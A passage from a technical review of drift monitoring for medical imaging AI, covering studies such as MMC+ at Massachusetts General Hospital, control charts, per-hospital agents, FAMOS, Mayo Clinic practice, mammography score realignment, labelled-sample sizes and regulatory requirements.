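The CheXstray team later tested a revised score, MMC+, on a change that occurred naturally. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* covers all 90,581 chest X-ray examinations that the team could retrieve from Massachusetts General Hospital for July 2019 to June 2021. The team trained a classifier for nine findings on the first three months, used October to December 2019 as the reference set and replayed the following 18 months. Several of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring products.

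They replaced the autoencoder with MedImageInsight, a large public encoder for medical images that produces 1,024 features. In their view, an autoencoder trained at each hospital captures too little of a medical image, and retraining it changes the feature vectors, which invalidates every earlier comparison with the reference set.

MMC+ also measures distances instead of testing for significance. It corrects for sample size by subtracting the distance between two random parts of the reference set, each as large as the current window, and repeats this 20 times to estimate the uncertainty. The researchers also ran an MMD test like Kore and colleagues' on the same stream, and its p-values repeatedly dropped below 0.05 without any substantial change in the data. A typical 30-day window in this replay contains over 4,000 images, enough to make a trivial difference statistically significant.

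In MMC+, a higher score means a larger change. The alarm threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If a score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability that it reaches T is at most

1/(1 + T²).

Setting this to 1% gives T = √99 ≈ 9.95, which the researchers round to 10. With one window a day, that would mean at most about four false alarms a year. However, the mean and standard deviation come from three months of heavily overlapping windows, which may not capture how much the hospital's X-rays normally vary over a year.

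The score was steady in January and February 2020, rose quickly from mid-March and stayed high until the end. Its three parts (metadata, image features and predictions) rose together. Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March, and the score stayed below 10 for only the first 27 daily windows after that. This puts the alarm at about 6 April, nearly four weeks after the declaration. The team also tried windows of 15 and 45 days and found the usual trade-off between speed and noise.

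None of the 234 windows before 10 March raised a false alarm, but only about 69 of them end in 2020. The rest come from the months that supplied the training data and the reference set, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems.

To see whether the score was related to performance, the researchers calculated how often each finding's AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average. These are some of the results:

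| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 85% | 81% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

An AUROC outside the normal range was not always worse. The AUROC for an enlarged heart fell and stayed low, but the one for lung opacity improved from May 2020. The researchers call the score a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. The normal range looks too narrow, since the AUROC for an enlarged heart lay outside it 29% of the time even when the score was low. The table in effect compares the periods before and after the start of the pandemic, so anything else that changed in spring 2020 would show the same pattern.

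The metadata suggest why the classifier struggled with enlarged hearts. Front-to-back views, which make the heart look bigger, rose from under 20% of the X-rays before the pandemic to over 40% by mid-2020. A monitor based only on image features would have shown that the X-rays had changed, but not that the view was a likely reason.

Separate scores for different parts of the hospital also showed a difference that a single hospital-wide score would have hidden. In the emergency department, the score rose and stayed high. In an outpatient operating room, the number of X-rays dropped, the uncertainty grew and a 50-day gap followed, after which the score showed no lasting change.

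### Labels from radiology reports

In the two pandemic replays, average AUROC was stable at Trillium, while in Massachusetts AUROC rose for some findings and fell for others. Averaging could explain the difference, because gains and losses cancel out. But both results depend on labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues used a rule-based language program for the Trillium reports. The Massachusetts team used a large language model, whose labels for five other findings were so inconsistent that the team excluded those findings.

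Radiologists may well describe the same shadow differently during a pandemic. If they begin to write "pneumonia" where they once wrote "opacity", the labels drawn from their reports change even though the X-ray does not. A measured fall in AUROC could then come from the change in wording, and a stable AUROC could hide a real loss in performance. The Massachusetts team warns against monitoring models through the content of reports because new radiologists or templates can change it, and the same objection applies to the team's own performance curves.

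### Control charts for radiology streams

Factories have long used control charts to decide whether a machine has gone out of adjustment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to images. The study, led from the US Food and Drug Administration, is a simulation rather than a replay of a hospital archive. The researchers built 60-day streams of 100 images a day from public datasets and increased the share of unsuitable images after day 30.

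Their software gives each image one number, which is the similarity between its feature vector and the average vector of the training images. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm if the day's average lies more than three standard deviations from normal. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller deviations. For a rise, the sum on day i is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

where x is the day's average, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A mirror-image sum tracks falls. Common settings are an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm when the sum exceeds four. If the average rises by 1.5 standard deviations and stays there, the sum grows by 1 a day and passes 4 on the fifth day. The three-sigma chart would normally miss such a change.

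| Unsuitable images | Share before and after day 30 | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices from the wrong angle | 0–1%, then 3–5% | Alarm on day 34 | Alarm after two days |
| Other scans among chest X-rays | 0–1%, then 2–4% | Poor at detecting the shift | Alarm on day 31 |

A CUSUM chart also quickly detected children's X-rays among those of adults, but it had raised false alarms before the shift. These delays are short even though only a few images a day were of the wrong kind. However, a CT scan among chest X-rays is far more unusual than an additional male patient.

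The test closest to a change of hospital checked X-rays one at a time. Zamzmi and colleagues set the software's limits using NIH X-rays and applied them to PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The software flagged 85% of the PadChest X-rays, but also 17% of the NIH ones. At 100 X-rays a day, that would mean about 17 false flags, so it would be useful only for batches of images.

An autoencoder failed on the CT task, flagging 1.4% of the slices from the wrong angle and 1.1% of the correct ones, which is no better than chance. Two other networks flagged about 98% of the wrong-angle slices, but they had trained with labels marking the wrong angles, which a hospital would not have for an unknown change. The autoencoder did much better at separating other scans from chest X-rays, flagging 91% of the other scans. Zamzmi and colleagues found that all the slices in the CT task lay at similar distances from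 the average vector. Two groups can lie at the same distance in different directions, so an MMD test on the whole vectors might still have told them apart.

### One monitor per hospital

A company whose model runs at many hospitals could monitor all the predictions together or each hospital's separately. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) compares these options in a simulation. The model uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. Four data sources stand in for four hospitals. Each has a software agent, a small program that uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the model's latest predictions with a reference set, without analysing the images.

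The researchers replaced stretches of predictions with random values and counted how often the agents detected the change. The sensitivity and specificity in the table are calculated over altered and unaltered batches of predictions, not over patients.

| Reference set | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for all hospitals | 55% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Pooled data from all hospitals | 90% | 65% | 0.72 |
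| The hospital's own earlier data | 86% | 86% | 0.77 |
| The hospital's first live batch | 66% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Pooled data, gradually adapted | 82% | 79% | 0.74 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. The single monitor missed almost half of the altered batches, because a change at one hospital is hard to detect when its predictions are mixed with those of the other three. Agents that used the pooled reference set raised false alarms on 35% of unaltered batches, presumably because each hospital differed from the pool from the start.

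The adaptive version begins with the pooled data and gives the hospital's own predictions more weight over time:

reference = λ × pooled distribution + (1 − λ) × hospital's distribution

with λ falling from 1. It updates only when the test finds no change, so that a sudden fault does not enter the reference. A slow decline could still enter it, one small step at a time, if no step is large enough to raise an alarm.

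These rankings are tentative. The F1 scores varied by about 0.2 between simulations, more than the differences in the table, and two of the hospitals had reference sets of only 11 and 14 patients. Random predictions are also weak evidence of how a real scanner would affect the model.

Rafael-Palou and colleagues propose that hospitals share only a yes or no from each agent on whether it has detected a change. The severity score is the fraction of agents that report one, so one alarm among four hospitals gives 0.25. A single alarm suggests a local cause, while simultaneous alarms at all four suggest a common one, such as a faulty software update.

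### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

For *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed monitoring software in two NHS trusts, which run groups of public hospitals in the United Kingdom. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the software. The software ran two commercial AI products on 898 old chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. The X-rays stayed on the hospital network, and only combined results without patient identities went to a central dashboard.

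The image monitor reduced the features from a large encoder to 27 principal components and calculated how far each X-ray lay from the batch average. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays, most of them for a visible reason such as poor positioning, an implant or an image artefact. But the researchers had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the batch's own distances, so the monitor would flag the most unusual X-rays, close to a tenth of the total, in almost any batch, and it can't detect whether the whole batch has changed.

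A second monitor used CUSUM charts to check whether each product reported a finding more or less often than expected for the patients' age and sex. Luis and colleagues set the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. If a product normally reports a finding in 10% of X-rays, the chart for a doubling adds 0.60 to a running sum for each positive result and subtracts 0.10 for each negative one. The sum tends to fall at the normal rate and rise at doubled odds, when about 18% of results are positive. The charts gave signals for three findings with one product and one with the other. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false signal and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts, so some of the four signals may be due to chance.

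FAMOS also records how often clinicians accept the product's answer. Four readers at each trust reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions. Acceptance didn't increase at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session, according to the statistical model. Those readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the product was right, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations without labels.

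The image and output results cover only the first trust, because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late. The study shows that the software can run at two trusts without moving any X-rays, but does not compare the two trusts' images.

Such a comparison would require hospitals to share more data. For an MMD test, the original hospitals must send their feature vectors to the new hospital, or the new hospital must send its vectors to them. If the features come from an autoencoder, its decoder can turn them back into approximate images, so the features are sensitive data. Zamzmi and colleagues' chart requires sharing only the average vector and the limits, but it reduces each image to one number.

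### Alarms without a response

Staff did not act on an alarm in any of these studies. Someone at Massachusetts General Hospital could have labelled a few hundred X-rays in April 2020 and perhaps discovered the problem with enlarged hearts. A replay can't show whether anyone would have had time to do this during a pandemic, or how many false alarms they would have investigated before they stopped looking. Luis and colleagues also left corrective action out of their study. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, cites a similar finding by Rajagopal and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that proposals for maintaining medical AI relied largely on retrospective, simulated or synthetic data.

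An experiment in the MMC+ study comes closest to testing a response to an alarm. The researchers used data from October to December 2020 as the new reference set, and from January 2021 the score returned to its normal range. They intend this step for a hospital that has already checked the model and repaired any fault. A new reference set changes only the monitor, so if the classifier still misread enlarged hearts in January, those errors would have continued after the alarm stopped.

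## Live clinical use: what hospitals and regulators do with drift alarms

Few hospitals have published figures on how they monitor imaging models in service. None of the accounts below clearly shows a drift alarm on unlabelled images followed by a confirmed loss of diagnostic accuracy. When staff traced a problem to its cause, the cause was usually simple, such as a renamed scan or images too large for the software.

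Some hospitals do not monitor their models. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), ten participants were not monitoring AI because many of their projects were still in early validation. A fairly common monitoring method was to compare the model's results with radiologists' reports by hand, which measures agreement retrospectively.

### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

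*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed itself. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images rather than diagnose disease.

The team began systematic monitoring in spring 2024. Software emails IT staff about technical failures every day. Every week, the team reviews how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether scan settings or patient demographics have drifted. An alert goes out if a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its previous range. The drift checks use the information stored with the images, so they could miss a change in appearance that leaves the settings the same.

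For four algorithms, the team also counts how often radiologists accept a result, reject it or send it back for correction. For three, it keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected by hand, so it collects labels from routine work.

Cook and colleagues describe four investigations in detail.

| Signal | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero | Someone had changed the scan's description, so no scans reached the algorithm | Support staff ran it on request until the team had corrected the routing rules |
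| Weekly runs of a prostate algorithm fell to zero | A change in the technical architecture had cut off its images | The team retired it because an alternative was already in use |
| Radiologists' responses to body-composition results jumped | A new user was responding to the wrong algorithm's results | The team improved its training materials |
| An algorithm for arteries of the head and neck failed more and more often | New CT scanners produced very large images with thin slices | The team stopped sending it such images and developed a new model |

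A feature-based monitor would have missed the first two problems, because there were no new images to compare.

The fourth comes closest to an acquisition shift that affected patient care. Failures rose through much of 2024, but each one looked different, and the team found the pattern only at the annual review. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. The new rules exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The harm was lost time, though, and the team identified the problem from a count of failures. Cook and colleagues report no drift alarm that led them to discover a fall in accuracy.

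Many hospital algorithms run too rarely for a statistical test on images to be practical. In their figures, one algorithm accounts for over three-quarters of the weekly runs, and eight of the 17 run fewer than 50 times a week. At four runs a week, a test window of 250 would take more than a year to fill.

### Five networks that check a bleeding detector

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, monitor a commercial model that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Hospitals usually can't access the inner workings of such a product, so the researchers trained five other networks for the same task and counted how many agreed with the product on each scan. This is output-based monitoring, but it assesses one patient at a time, so it could warn radiologists while they read the scan.

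They tested it on 2,919 CT examinations. The last column follows from their counts.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

At least one network disagreed with the product in 77% of the cases that the product got wrong, but also in 36% of those it got right. Warning a radiologist about every disagreement would therefore cause many false alarms. The researchers chose stricter rules, under which a radiologist is warned about a positive result if at most two networks agree with it, and about a negative result only if none does. Even so, the warnings about negative results weren't worthwhile where bleeding was rare. At a prevalence of 5%, the false-alarm rate for these results was 1.4% and the relative gain in accuracy was only 0.41%.

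Most of the 138 errors that all five networks shared involved very small bleeds or features that looked like blood. A new scanner could likewise cause all six models to make the same errors, so agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over weeks as a drift signal, but their reported experiments assess single cases.

The networks need no labels once they are running, but the researchers trained them on up to 18,370 labelled examinations. Like the FAMOS software that Luis and colleagues installed at two NHS trusts, the monitor processed archived images, so the study can't show that an alarm ever preceded a loss of accuracy in live service.

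### Shifts in live data

Google's mammography system provides the clearest live imaging example of a shift that required action. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial that ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care. The trial found a distribution shift, and the system's decision threshold needed recalibration.

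That does not confirm a loss of accuracy, which would have been hard to measure at any one site. In the archived part of the study, the cancer detection rate was 7.5 to 9.3 per 1,000 women, depending on whether the AI took part. At those rates, 9,266 cases would yield about 70 to 86 detected cancers, or six or seven per site.

The closest live counterpart to an autoencoder monitor works on blood and bone marrow samples, not images. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes its use with a network that detects leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. The monitor raises an alert when a sample's reconstruction error is too high. In six months, 26 of 874 samples (3%) triggered an alert, mostly because of isolated unusual cases.

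The laboratory treats the process as drifting only if at least five samples on the same day deviate in the same direction, and this never happened. The rule prevents nearly all false alarms, but it is hard to trigger in a laboratory that receives about seven samples per working day. If a fault raised the share of samples with high error tenfold, from 3% to 30%, at least five of seven would exceed the limit on only about 3% of days, so the laboratory would take about seven weeks on average to notice.

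In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals keep a standard log of every use of an AI model, including its inputs, its outputs and, where possible, what happened to the patient. They tested the log in four places, none with an imaging model. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model predicted circulatory failure in intensive care. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, its average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last laboratory test became older. A low score could therefore reflect old data rather than a healthy patient. Earlier development work had found only a small effect because it left out time points with missing measurements. The log revealed the problem because it linked predictions to outcomes.

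In an imaging department, such a log could store an identifier for each scan. After an alarm, staff could retrieve the affected scans and have experts label some of them.

### Realigning mammography scores

A new scanner can make a model's threshold wrong even if the model ranks patients just as well. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect breast cancer and chose its threshold on images from Hologic scanners in the United Kingdom, setting it where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then applied the model to three other makes of scanner. The AUROC was about 0.89 on all of them, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted on each.

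To correct this without labels, they replaced each new score with the reference score of the same rank:

1. The software collects the model's scores on the reference images and on recent images from the new scanner.
2. For each new score, it calculates the share of new images that score lower.
3. It replaces the score with the one that has the same share of reference images below it.

Suppose 10% of reference images score above the threshold of 0.5, but 30% of images from the new scanner do. If 10% of the new images score above 0.7, the software maps a score of 0.7 to 0.5, so the model again flags 10% of images. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

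The table shows the effect on Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Scanner and country | Before realignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, United Kingdom | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare, United Kingdom | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Only the Hungarian images showed a large gain. On the other two scanners, realignment mostly restored the balance between missed cancers and false positives. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that the British and Hungarian patients may also differ. The authors accepted this, so the scanner may not explain the whole drop in Hungary.

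The team also tried the method on Camelyon17. Before realignment, its model had a Youden's index of 0.859 at the fifth hospital. Half the patches contained tumour, so this corresponds to an accuracy of about 93%, compared with 70.3% for Koh and colleagues' baseline. Realignment barely improved the model's performance because there was little to correct.

Roschewitz and colleagues simulated the software update by sharpening the Hologic images from a certain week onwards, as a manufacturer's change to the image processing might. Sensitivity and specificity immediately diverged. The software refitted the realignment each week to the previous two weeks' images, about 500 examinations, and soon restored the balance between them. In the first week after the update, however, it was still using only older images, so some patients would have received scores that weren't corrected for the change.

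About 250 examinations (1,000 images) from the new scanner were enough for good results. The team recommends realigning each scanner separately, so that an update to one doesn't affect the scores from the others.

### When realignment does damage

Realignment assumes that cancer is about as common among the new patients as among the reference patients. This is often reasonable for screening programmes with similar populations, but it would be wrong if the hospital started using the model in a clinic for women with symptoms.

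Suppose 10 of every 1,000 screened women have cancer, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 8 women with cancer and 99 without, a total of 107. In the symptom clinic, 100 of every 1,000 women have cancer, so the model flags 80 women with cancer and 90 without, a total of 170. Realignment would correct this rise as if the scanner had caused it, bringing the total back to 107. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the model would then flag only about 67 women with cancer and 40 without. Sensitivity would fall from 80% to 67%, and the model would miss 13 more women with cancer.

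The method also assumes that the model still ranks patients correctly. If a faulty detector blurs every image and the scores become almost random, realignment will still produce the usual share of positive results, but many will go to the wrong women. Realignment could also hide the fault from an output-based monitor that received the realigned scores, because their distribution would be the same as before and no alarm would sound. A hospital should therefore monitor the original scores too.

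A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* asked how an automatic system would avoid correcting the wrong kind of shift. At another reviewer's suggestion, the authors added an experiment that changed only the share of tumour patches in the Camelyon17 data. Realignment altered the model's predictions more when that share changed more. A large correction is therefore a useful warning, but staff can't tell from its size whether it is safe.

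The paper suggests waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that someone can look for other causes, and monitoring patient characteristics such as age. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the reference set to match before realigning. If it can't tell what caused the shift, it shouldn't realign automatically.

### What to do after an alarm

Badea and colleagues recommend that when image features trigger an alarm but the model's outputs haven't changed, staff should check the scanner settings, image processing and routing. Staff should recalibrate or roll back the model only if its outputs, delayed labels or a rule agreed in advance support doing so. These recommendations and the Mayo Clinic's experience suggest responding to alarms in the following order.

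1. **Check the data.** Staff confirm that the right scans are reaching the model in the usual numbers. They look for a new scanner, a software update, a different image size or inverted colours, and compare the patients' ages and departments with those in the reference set. This needs no labels and may take only minutes. If the cause is a routing fault, they fix it and check that the alarm stops.
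2. **Compare the outputs.** They compare the share of positive results and the average probability for each finding with the reference period, separately for each scanner. Badea and colleagues advise leaving out outputs that never change. A large change makes the next step urgent. Stable outputs are reassuring but don't rule out a loss of accuracy.
3. **Label a small sample.** Experts label randomly chosen recent cases without seeing the model's answers. The sample should come from the affected scanner or department if the first two steps have identified one. Where possible, biopsies or follow-up should supply the labels, because an expert may have trouble with the same poor images as the model.
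4. **Restrict, recalibrate or withdraw the model.** If the errors come from one type of image, the hospital can stop sending those images to the model, as the Mayo Clinic did with very large CT images. If the model still ranks patients well but its threshold is wrong, recalibration may be enough. If the ranking has got worse, the hospital should withdraw the model until someone has repaired and retested it.

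A model that decides which scans radiologists read first, or which they don't read at all, can do harm before the labels are ready. The hospital should restrict such a model as soon as its outputs look wrong and label a sample of scans afterwards.

How often staff go through these steps depends on the expected run time the hospital chose. Most false alarms should end at the second step, before they take up an expert's time.

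### How many labels confirm a fall from 93% to 85%

These are roughly the accuracies of Koh and colleagues' baseline at the Camelyon17 training hospitals and at the fourth hospital. Suppose the hospital knows from validation that the model used to be 93% accurate. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false conclusion if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of confirming a real fall to 85%. The approximate number of labelled cases is

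n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. With p₀ = 0.93 and p₁ = 0.85, the two square roots are 0.255 and 0.357, and

n = (0.420 + 0.301)² / 0.08² ≈ 82.

For a 90% chance of confirming the fall, the formula gives 121.

A hospital could label 100 cases and conclude that accuracy has fallen if it finds 12 or more errors. An unchanged model, with 93% accuracy, would make 7 errors on average, and a model whose accuracy had fallen to 85% would make 15. Based on exact binomial probabilities, the hospital would have a 4.7% chance of wrongly concluding that an unchanged model had become less accurate, and an 84% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. An expert who needs three minutes per case could label the sample in five hours.

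Fewer than 12 errors wouldn't prove that the model is fine. With 8 errors in 100 cases, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 15%, so accuracy could still have fallen substantially.

Three complications can increase the number:

- **The old accuracy is uncertain.** If the hospital has to measure both the old and the new accuracy from fresh samples, it needs about 189 cases from each period.
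- **The cases are related.** For m patches from each slide, with a correlation of ρ between errors on the same slide, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 patches per slide and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the hospital would need 280 patches instead of 100. Labelling one patch from each of 100 slides would be more efficient.
- **The question is about missed disease.** To confirm that sensitivity has fallen from 93% to 85%, the hospital needs about 100 patients who have the disease. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample would have to include 5,000 patients.

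The hospital can reduce the third problem by labelling a larger share of the cases the model flagged, where disease is more common, than of the others. It must then weight the results by each group's share of all cases. But most missed cases are among the many unflagged images, so estimates of sensitivity will remain imprecise unless the sample is large.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices, including diagnostic software. Fang and colleagues describe the FDA's proposed life-cycle approach to AI devices, which extends evaluation beyond approval to continuous monitoring in real use. FDA guidance generally makes recommendations that aren't legally binding, so the proposal doesn't by itself oblige a hospital or manufacturer to test incoming images for drift.

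The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. It doesn't specify a test for changes in input images.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further, though its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply to medical devices in October 2026. It requires providers of high-risk AI to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use such a system must monitor its operation and, if they control the input data, ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The duty on input data comes closest to requiring hospitals to monitor those data, and a drift monitor could help them meet it. But the Act doesn't prescribe a statistical comparison, a reference set or a false-alarm rate.

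Regulation also limits what a hospital may do after an alarm. Roschewitz and colleagues note that a cleared medical device is still strictly controlled after release, especially where software would alter its parameters without supervision. Developers can agree a "change protocol" with regulators that sets out permitted changes in advance and includes human oversight. A hospital that uses a commercial product can usually stop sending it certain scans or stop using it, but would probably need the manufacturer to realign the scores.
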